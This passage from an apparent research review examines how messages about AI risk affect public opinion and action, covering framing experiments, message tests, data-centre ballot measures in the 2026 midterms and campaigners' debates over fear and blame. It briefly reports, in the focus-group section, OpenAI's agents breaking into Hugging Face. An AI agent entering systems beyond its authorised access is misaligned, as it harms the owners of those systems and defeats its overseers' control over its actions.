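The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm and, in the first experiment, immediate harm as well. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment suggests distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051), and the third experiment did not replicate it. The *p*-value in the third experiment implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely, at least among Americans. Half of the participants in the second experiment were British.

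People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they expected both kinds to have about the same impact if they happened. Many may have been picturing something milder than the end of humanity, since one would expect people to rate the impact of that far above the impact of biased software.

Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. That claim is about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, notes that warnings about extinction could still divert funding or regulators' attention, which an experiment on the public can't test.

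Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether people supported and signed a petition for responsible AI development. Signing would be closer to political action than anything Johanna measured, but their main results don't include it.

### Longer texts and a public talk

Longer texts can change general opinions of AI considerably. In a May 2024 experiment, about 3,000 Americans received a one-sentence definition of AI. One randomly chosen group also received a mock news article of around 400 words on the benefits of AI, and another received one on its risks. The risks were mostly present harms, such as surveillance and students failing to learn to write. On seven-point scales, the article about risks worsened people's expectations for jobs, health care and other areas of life by 0.80 points, but it increased support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points. Perhaps support was harder to raise because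 it was already high. The article about benefits improved expectations by 0.40 points and had no clear effect on support for regulation.

The loss of participants may have inflated these effects. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no similar test. The control group had 1,330 people in the end, and the article groups had 829 and 877. Unless the researchers deliberately made the control group larger, the article groups lost about a third of their readers, and those who stayed were probably more attentive than average.

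A frightening text about catastrophe had a similarly uneven effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found that it makes little difference. To check that reading could change opinions in one sitting at all, they also gave some people a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. One extract compared the power of future AI to that of nuclear weapons. The 97 people included in the analysis took a survey before and after reading.

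Hou and colleagues measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. People's view of AI's effect on society became more negative, and the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change. Their confidence in safety testing fell, with a Bayes factor of 37. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their fear of losing control of AI changed, though this is the danger that matters most to many campaigners.

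The packet didn't seem to make people blame AI developers more. Hou and colleagues described cases of harm, such as a chatbot giving a restaurant customer the wrong opening hours, and asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility. The data were 3.3 times as likely if developers' responsibility hadn't changed as if it had. This is weak evidence, and blaming a developer for a chatbot's mistake is very different from blaming one for endangering humanity. But it suggests that a warning doesn't automatically produce the blame that anger depends on.

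Of these questions, only the one about AI's effect on society was the same before and after the reading. Confidence in safety testing might have fallen because the second set of questions was harder to answer optimistically. Four other groups in the study took the same surveys, so comparing the Doomsday group with them would have been a better test than looking at how its own answers changed.

The evidence from a public event at Harvard in March 2026 is weaker still, because it had no comparison group. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then presented counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before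 and after.

People's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, using the middle of each of the seven ranges they could choose from. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, and 29 of the 35 who changed their answer raised it. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this exaggerates how much people changed their minds because it reflects a move of only one range.

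Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This fits the idea that warnings have more effect on people who haven't heard them before, but the groups were very small, the audience had chosen to spend an evening on AI extinction, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

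To test whether texts persuade experts, Field randomly assigned the AI experts in his survey one of four readings, including a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. With 111 respondents, only about 28 people read each text, enough to detect a very large effect but not a modest one.

### Jobs and children, or extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues make the best-known case against leading with extinction in messages about AI risk. The Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations jointly produced their paper. All three have an interest in how to mobilise people, which may affect their conclusions but doesn't make the data wrong.

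Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, covering six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They report that existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Scores varied least among the messages about children, which seemed to work regardless of wording.

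The wording mattered more for other themes. Each theme had only three messages, and one first-person line about an unreliable AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as the best about as often as the worst. The particular wording of the existential risk messages may have hurt their results too, and three sentences can't represent every way of warning about extinction.

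The scores are only relative, so they don't show how many people any message would move. Suppose a message about jobs persuaded 5% of readers to sign a petition and one about extinction persuaded 4%. If most people slightly preferred the first, it could win nearly every comparison, and the scores would make the gap look much bigger than one percentage point.

In the five-country survey, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. More people thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind (42%) than thought they did (33%). These answers show that people already have grievances a campaign could use, but nobody in the survey read competing messages.

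Trippenbach and colleagues also used the survey to find people who might take action. They sorted respondents into 20 groups and singled out five, partly because their members were already more likely to take civic action. They recommend two of the five, which they call Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians. These groups are predictably more active, since that was one reason for choosing them, and the survey doesn't show that messages about jobs or children would make them act on AI.

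The paper gives three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction might fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. It cites research on other subjects for these claims, and its own results don't fit the claim about death well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, although they must also have reminded people of death. The paper also treats public interest in teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots as a model for campaigners, although those stories are about death too.

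The paper's main evidence besides surveys is online search data. Few people searched for "AI extinction" after the open letters of 2023, and few searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine. The timing suggests that the coverage increased interest in regulation. But Raine's story involved a child, a harm that had already happened and a company that his parents were suing. Search data can't show whether people responded to the tragedy or to having someone to blame.

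A lack of mass protest also doesn't clearly show that extinction messages failed, because nobody knows how many people would have protested by 2025 if campaigners had spent those years talking about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that their strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change", but this is a prediction, since their data include no laws or campaigns.

### Making a distant danger seem real

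Experiments on other issues suggest that an abstract danger can be made to feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about how a policy problem would affect their own lives. They ran two experiments, one on cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and one on cyberattacks on satellites (894 people). Writing their own story made the problem feel closer to people than reading an expert's story on the same subject did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second.

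In the satellite experiment, support for action was 0.54 standard deviations higher than with the expert's story, but in the science funding experiment it was only 0.16 higher. The science funding effect wasn't significant relative to writing about something unrelated. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that satellite security is less polarising. If so, AI might be more like satellites for now, since the parties are not far apart on it. But campaigners can't assume that making extinction feel close will lead readers to support their policies.

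A real incident may do more than a story to make catastrophe seem plausible. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first groups heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about catastrophic risks, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second groups heard about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most hadn't known about it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

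The change might not be due to the incident alone. Engagious also told the second groups that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. The second groups contained different people from the first, and Engagious doesn't say how many took part or who paid for the research. The incident also gave people a company to blame, so their horror may have included anger.

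Engagious found that people in the first round supported all six policies it described, including outside testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more open to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. People may therefore not need to be frightened to approve of a safety law, though they might still need a stronger reason to campaign for one.

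### Messages that name someone responsible

*UK Compass*, a report by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, is the closest thing to a test of blame. It uses a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults in Britain from December 2025. Respondents rated how persuasive five policy messages were, moment by moment, from 0 to 100. The highest-scoring messages all named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages that named nobody and offered no concrete plan did well while people were listening but much worse when they thought about them afterwards.

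These results can't show how much naming someone helped, because the successful messages also described a consequence and a remedy. If the remedy was the main reason they persuaded people, the same messages might have scored as well without an accusation. The respondents also rated how persuasive the messages were, but not how angry they felt.

*UK Compass* also tested a message that presented regulation as a way to rein in the power of technology billionaires. It was the only framing that appealed to both Green and Reform UK voters, who agree on little else. Even among Reform voters, a majority preferred it to a pro-business alternative. This suggests that whom a message blames could matter more than its emotional tone, but people were choosing between opposing positions on regulation. A fair test of blame would have compared two arguments for the same regulation, only one of which mentioned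 billionaires.

Some message tests are meant to help a party win support. Blue Rose Research, whose surveys in early 2026 ranked AI 29th in importance out of 39 issues, also examined how politicians might talk about it. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique by a technology policy think tank, notes that the last slide of Blue Rose's presentation is about which AI rhetoric most "increases support for Democrats". A message could do that by attacking technology companies without making anyone more likely to press for an AI law, and it could even put Republicans off the idea.

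*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), an experiment registered in June 2026 and scheduled for the second half of that month, may show whether worry about jobs leads people to seek political or private solutions. Its registration lists no results yet. About 1,500 participants each watch a video about how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated topic. The researchers then ask for their views on AI regulation and record whether they opt in to improving their skills. If the video about replacement increases opt-ins but not support for regulation, that would fit what Trippenbach and colleagues heard in focus groups, where people thought it was up to them to retrain.

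Later in the survey, half of the participants also read that AI may increase the returns to owning businesses and other assets, which are concentrated among wealthier households. People could find this unfair, but the message doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Participants are then asked about taxing wealth, so the experiment can show whether the message changes their views on such taxes, but not whether it makes them angry at AI companies.

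### How to test threat and blame together

A better experiment would vary the danger and the blame separately. Every message would begin, "Nobody outside the company tested this AI system before its release." Half of the participants would then read that such systems sometimes give people wrong advice, and the other half that some researchers fear such systems could escape human control and kill people. Within each half, some would read that official testers needed more time, and the rest that Company X had broken a promise to allow outside tests. Every message would end with the same form for emailing a representative about compulsory testing.

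The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of people who send the email.

| | Blames nobody | Blames Company X |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | 4% | 6% |
| **Loss of control** | 5% | 9% |

The average effect of the greater danger is ((5 − 4) + (9 − 6)) / 2 = 2 percentage points. The average effect of blame is ((6 − 4) + (9 − 5)) / 2 = 3 points. In the table, each also makes the other more effective. The greater danger adds three points when the message blames the company but only one when it doesn't, an interaction of 3 − 1 = 2 points. In this example, a campaign would do best by combining the two.

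Detecting an interaction takes many more people than detecting an average effect of the same size. With these rates, the researchers would need about 4,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting the two-point effect of danger, but about 17,600 for the same chance of detecting the two-point interaction. A smaller experiment could compare fear with blame, but it couldn't reliably show whether a campaign should use both.

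The researchers should write the four versions for perhaps ten incidents, so that their results don't depend on a single text, as Johanna's did. The incidents should be real, since the emails would go to real politicians, and both explanations for the missing tests would have to be partly true in each case. That would rule out some incidents, but it would keep the emails close to what an honest campaign could say.

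The researchers should record whether people actually send an email instead of asking whether they would. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) provides a model. It studied how well chatbots persuade people, not how people respond to AI risk, but it linked each of eight political issues to a real British petition and the organisation behind it. An experiment on AI could offer a petition as well as the email, since some people who won't write to a politician will sign a petition.

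A separate random sample should read the messages and report their fear, their anger, their estimate of the risk, whether they believe the message and whether they think an email would help. Asking the main sample these questions before the email form might change what people do, and asking afterwards might record how sending the email made them feel. The separate sample would show whether the blaming messages made people angrier and whether they lowered people's estimates of the risk, as Lerner and Keltner's theory predicts.

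Even this design wouldn't prove that anger caused the emails, since a broken promise is also evidence that voluntary commitments aren't enough. Using several incidents would help a little. Anger would be a more likely explanation if, among incidents that readers thought were equally good arguments for a law, the ones that angered them most also produced the most extra emails.

The researchers should contact everyone again after a month, whether or not they sent an email, and offer a second action without repeating the message. A random half could first read Company X's reply to the accusation, because a real company would defend itself. The researchers should keep people in their original groups for the analysis and check whether more people dropped out of one group than another.

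## Did concern about AI turn into votes and organised opposition in 2026?

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. They chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress the same day, which some commentators partly credited to anger at the AI industry. The local results are good evidence of organised opposition to data centres. It is much harder to tell whether AI changed anyone's vote for Congress, because Republicans had so many other problems.

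### Why worry had so little political effect

For years, politicians could ignore widespread worry about AI with little risk of losing votes, because few voters made it a priority. When Navigator, a Democratic-leaning polling project, asked people in December 2025 to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, only 7% chose AI (Navigator Research, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AI also ranked low in the January survey by Blue Rose Research, even though its importance had grown more over the previous year than that of any other issue.

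Senior congressional staffers also expected AI to matter less to voters than living costs. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Inflation and living costs were named by 93%, and AI or data centres by 6%.

AI then rose faster than any other issue Navigator tested. The share who made it a priority reached 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in early October, about level with crime and taxes. AI was still far behind the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). Support for more regulation of AI grew much less, from 60% in December to 66% in October. Many of the people who came to see AI as urgent had therefore probably wanted it regulated already.

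The rise followed the break-in at Hugging Face and the September warnings, but it also coincided with fights over data centres and an election campaign. Navigator did not ask people why AI had become a priority. When it asked for their top two concerns about AI, 44% chose a category that combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so we can't tell how many had existential risk in mind.

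AI's apparent importance also depends on how hard a question makes people choose.

| Poll, 2026 | What respondents did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Named the single most important issue in their vote for Congress | Under 1% (AI and data centres) |
| Navigator, early October | Chose five priorities for the president and Congress | 21% |
| Pew, released 8 October | Rated the importance of each of 16 issues to their vote | 44% said very important |
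| Exit poll, 3 November | Rated the effect of each of five issues on their vote | 56% said crucial or major (AI and data centres) |

The first figure comes from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI. The Pew figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), in which AI ranked only 11th, behind the economy, which 84% called very important.

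### The fight over data centres

Opposition to data centres grew out of local disputes. In Memphis, Black-led groups challenged the lack of public oversight and the pollution from a facility belonging to Elon Musk's xAI. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national movement to these groups. By one count, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centres by mid-2026.

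Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimates that such groups held up $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion between March and June 2025 (Mother Jones, *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers*, 2025). Opponents blocked 14 of these 33 projects and delayed the other 19. Companies were also proposing many more data centres by then, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that a typical project met more resistance.

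In November 2025, two Democrats ousted Republicans from the commission that regulates Georgia's electric utility, an early sign that the issue could affect elections. Typical household bills had gone up on six occasions in two years, according to *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers Looms* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast. One of the winners, Peter Hubbard, said affordability was the main issue voters raised with him and data centres were "a very close second".

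Opposition to local data centres then grew quickly. Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026), another Navigator report, found that the share of Americans who would oppose a data centre in their own community rose from 32% in December 2025 to 58% in September 2026. The share strongly opposed doubled to 36%. The Annenberg surveys found a smaller rise over a shorter period.

When Navigator asked respondents to choose their main concerns about data centers from a list, 44% picked energy use and higher bills, 38% the use of scarce water, 29% less reliable electricity, and 24% secrecy and the lack of a say for residents. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults that let people explain their opposition in their own words. In that survey, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% their quality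 of life, including noise, and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Most opponents seem to object more to having a data center nearby than to what companies do inside it.

They also care about who profits. Organisers quoted by Mother Jones complain that companies put data centres in Black and poor communities, which get the pollution and the bills while others get the benefits. The complaint about bills is partly right. Data centres accounted for roughly 40% of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, when prices rose 6.9%, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026). But utilities were also paying to modernise the grid and protect it from storms and fires.

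### What the 41 measures did

The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) overstates the results. The article reports that at least six localities voted to ban construction and stop planned projects, but many other measures were milder. The most common kind, particularly in the Midwest, capped a facility's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Some measures only paused development, for example for 180 days.

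Wherever data center bans were on the ballot, voters approved them by wide margins. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard passed theirs with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

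Other tallies range from 33 measures to at least 50. The highest, a Ballotpedia count cited in *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026), covers the whole year, while some trackers stopped counting on election night. In every tally, the industry lost almost everywhere.

However, these towns are not typical of the country. Citizens' initiatives produced more than half of the measures, so many of the votes took place where opponents were already organised. Ohio alone had 21. The results show that organised opponents can easily win a local vote, even against a well-funded campaign. The group Data Center Resistance says technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

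### Much bigger than the protests about superintelligence

No protest about superintelligence has come close to this scale. The London march in February peaked at about 300 people, and Stop The AI Race's San Francisco rally in November drew about 150.

Marching takes more effort than marking another box when already at a polling station, so comparing signatures is fairer than comparing marchers with voters. With signatures, the gap disappears. Data Center Watch counted nearly 50,000 signatures against data centres between March and June 2025. The Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence has more than 134,000, although people anywhere in the world could sign it.

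Many people will sign a demand about superintelligence, but far fewer have joined a local group or attended an event. Someone who signs a petition against a data centre can go to the next council meeting and face the officials who will decide, whereas there is no such meeting for someone who signs a statement on superintelligence.

### One exit poll, reported by several networks

In the exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major factor. The combined 56% was the lowest of the five issues. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) reports combined figures of 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the Iran war and 73% for immigration enforcement.

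CNN and NBC both published results on AI from the same survey, so matching figures from the two networks don't confirm each other. Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* explains that the research firm SSRS conducted a single Voter Poll for the Associated Press, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and MS Now. SSRS interviewed about 75,000 voters in all 50 states before the polls closed and planned about 25,000 more interviews at polling places in 15 states.

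A syndicated story on NDTV Profit cites NBC for the claim that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, while CNN gave 57%. The discrepancy is suspicious because the networks share a source. State results from the same poll are close to CNN's figure, at 58% in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi. The two-thirds figure may be an early result or a mistake, and 57% is safer to use.

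Voters can also call an issue a factor without changing their vote because of it. The five combined shares add up to 382%, so the average voter described almost four of the five issues as at least a major factor. A lifelong Democrat who is furious about a data centre near her home can truthfully call it crucial, even if she would have voted for the same candidate had it never been built. The question doesn't record which side of the issue voters were on either, so a voter who wants more data centres could give the same answer.

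Some voters who opposed data centres clearly did not switch parties. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republicans. Most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats, but many would have done so anyway.

In an August survey reported in Talking Points Memo, 48% of those who opposed local data centres planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to planning to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits, which is some evidence that it influenced how people planned to vote. But people who had turned against Trump could have turned against data centres because he promoted them, and the researchers don't say in the published account whether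 they allowed for views of Trump.

Democrats also had a very good year regardless of AI. By 5 November they led the national House vote by about 12 points, according to Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026). Voters who put AI first were under 1% of the electorate in the New York Times/Siena poll. If all of them had switched from a Republican to a Democrat because of AI, the margin would have moved by less than two points, since each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. This isn't a strict upper limit, because an undecided voter could also switch over an issue that isn't her main one.

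Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute said the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The exit poll better supports the CBS News (2026) analysis that the election was a referendum on Trump. About six in ten voters said he was a factor in their House vote, and those who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats.

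It is also unclear from individual races how much opposition to data centres affected the results. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won by about five points in a state that Trump had carried three times. But Keith Durkin, a professor whose university polls the state, warned against attributing the result directly to data centres, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Democrats who ran partly on pausing data centre construction also won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, but they too benefited from the national swing towards their party.

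Public opposition may have had more effect on candidates than on voters. Before the election, 61% of registered voters told Pew they disliked political leaders who supported data centres near them, and 8% said they liked such leaders. Many Republican candidates moved away from Trump's position as election day approached. If candidates in both parties adjust to what voters want, an issue can change policy even if it doesn't affect who wins.

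When Quinnipiac asked voters more directly, nearly three-quarters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But the question left out everything else about the candidates, and a Republican who prefers guardrails may still not vote for a Democrat who promises them.

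### What the AI money bought

Two funding networks fought over AI policy during the campaign. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First wants stricter safeguards, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic has also given millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of the money is spent on elections.

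| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |

These figures come from an NDTV Profit story published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Leading the Future looks far more successful in them partly because it gave much of its support to candidates who were going to win anyway. For example, a network that backed 40 candidates who each had a 98% chance of winning and eight who each had a 50% chance would expect about 43 wins (40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.5) even if its money made no difference.

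Both networks spent little on the races where money might have mattered most. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Sledge analysed federal records up to late October and found that only 5% of direct spending by AI groups went to contested general election races. The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million spent on one candidate, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and was seeking a House seat in Manhattan.

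By the final count, Public First had spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that Manhattan Democrats rejected AI regulation. Nor does it clearly show that money decided the race, since the side that spent almost twice as much lost.

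Leading the Future also lost support because of the win. After an outcry from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, then lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, its most in any competitive general election race.

Public First could point to victories by two state legislators who had written major AI laws, but neither result shows how many votes a record on AI wins. Scott Wiener won a House seat in San Francisco, a city so Democratic that his real competition was other Democrats. Manny Rutinel won Colorado's 8th district, which was a harder test because it is a swing seat, but many Democrats might have won there in a year this favourable to their party.

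The networks' advertising can't show whether concern about AI turned into votes either. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) notes that their television and digital ads largely avoided AI. That suggests the networks thought other subjects would win more votes, although Leading the Future also had reason to avoid an unpopular cause. The candidates it funded didn't always agree with it. Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation after the group had spent more than $2 million on him.

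### Was it anger, or a demand people could win?

The data centre campaigns had much of what advocates of appealing to anger recommend. People had a grievance close to home, could see the building, and could name the company behind it. The industry had also become easy to campaign against, as Americans disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought the industry had too much influence over lawmakers, according to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026).

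But opponents could also win. Although no town can stop the development of superintelligence, a council can refuse a permit, and in some places residents can change the rules themselves. A ballot measure gives them a date, a simple question and a good chance of success, which together provide the efficacy that both Witte's model and the anger activism model require.

Virginia and Texas have some of the country's largest concentrations of data centres, but neither had any of the 41 local measures. States differ in whether residents can force a local vote, which may explain the pattern better than any difference in anger.

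Nobody measured how angry the opponents were. Journalists and organisers describe outrage, but the surveys mostly asked about concerns, and a person who thinks her well may run dry is probably also afraid. The exit poll found more angry voters than in 2024, according to CBS News (2026), but they were angry about how things were going in the country, not specifically about AI.

Researchers could learn more by comparing towns that face similar projects, some where residents can force a vote and some where they can't. They would need to measure fear and anger before the campaigns began. If angry residents organised in both kinds of town, that would point to anger as the cause. If they organised mainly where they could force a vote, the chance of winning would more likely explain it.

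Some politicians now blame the tech industry for AI's wider dangers. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own technology risks human extinction. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, wants a ban on superintelligence and campaigned on AI's effects on jobs and affordability. Because 2026 was such a good year for Democrats, their victories show at most that talking about these dangers didn't make them lose.

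National demands will be harder to win than local ones. An AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and Trump could veto it. Local opponents had more votes scheduled for December, in Arkansas on the 1st and North Dakota on the 15th. Senator Bernie Sanders has cited the November results in calling for a national ban on data centres. His campaign may show whether people who turned out to stop a local data centre will stay involved when the decision isn't made in their own town.

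## Which approach should campaigners take, and what are the risks of anger?

People who think advanced AI could kill everyone disagree about what to tell the public. Some want campaigners to state the danger bluntly, some want them to condemn the people creating it, and others would start with jobs, children and electricity bills. Some critics advise against building a mass movement, and others warn against treating AI companies as enemies. A campaigner can hold more than one of these views, because they partly answer different questions. Only the call to condemn plainly appeals to anger, though campaigns about bills or jobs often come to do so too.

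### Should campaigners say plainly that AI could kill everyone?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks people who work on AI policy hide what they believe and that their listeners can tell. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief invites others to treat it as shameful. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest warning from other guests was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought it could start within three years.

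Soares's main evidence is the response, before publication, to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly and a sixth gave a qualified statement. But few of the famous people they cold-emailed replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The endorsements show that some respected people will publicly support a blunt warning, but they don't show that blunt warnings get laws passed. When Soares wrote about the response, no member of Congress who had praised the book in private had been willing to endorse it publicly.

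Soares also disagrees with a friend about why the California AI bill SB 1047 failed. The bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. His friend, who helped draft it, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had never understood its purpose, since they talked about how regulation would help established companies or China. He also thinks that asking for annual reports on something that could kill everyone makes people suspicious.

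Soares admits that each of them could interpret the veto to fit what they already believed. The friend was later surprised by the book's endorsements but still wasn't sure that a bolder bill would have done better.

Some people who share Soares's worries object to his advice to act as if the threat were obvious. One replied that confidence helps, but that it is generally a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't see it that way. Soares says in a footnote that he means courage in what people say rather than in their tone, and that seeming arrogant can cause a backlash. A campaigner could follow both pieces of advice by saying that AI may kill everyone and then explaining why, as if to someone with good reason to doubt it.

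### Should they condemn the people building it?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller agrees with Soares but thinks campaigners should do more than describe the danger. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread that tcelferact started, he defended outrage, arguing that people who forbid themselves anger are left with little except despair. In a 2025 reply to Soares, he urged campaigners to stigmatise the people who lead, staff, fund and lobby for the companies trying to build superintelligence, and to call them evil.

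Miller argues mainly that campaigners lose credibility if they won't condemn the people responsible for the danger. He says people morally judge other people, and seldom abstract forces such as competition. If a mother told her neighbours that a man was endangering their children but refused to condemn him, they would conclude that she didn't believe it. Miller also expects stigma to push employees to leave, through shame and the loss of friends. He says campaigners should then offer them a way to regain acceptance by blowing the whistle on their former employers.

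Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, has been willing to criticise individuals. In November 2025, the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, even though he thought the technology such companies were building had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore called him a "sellout". Her approach has lost her some allies. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that she largely stopped commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum after its moderators reprimanded her for being upset that many of its users were "the problem".

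Another commenter accepted most of Miller's case but objected to calling individuals evil, arguing that this closes off conversation and makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. The commenter thought campaigners could still call the work evil and tell researchers that they will be responsible if it kills everyone. Miller answered that safety advocates had spent a decade talking politely to the laboratories, and even working inside them, while the danger grew. He would rather polarise the issue while campaigners still have some influence than wait until it is too late.

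### Should they start from present harms?

The argument for starting with issues other than extinction is that few people will march about extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that existential risk campaigners have mostly talked to one another and should join forces with people AI is already hurting. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says the worst-affected people will fight hardest. He calls job losses, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of a handful of investors and executives gathering unchecked power.

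John Sherman, who runs the non-profit GuardRail Now, worries mainly about extinction but wants to approach the subject by "side roads". He says campaigners need to persuade people that they can make a difference more than that superintelligence is bad.

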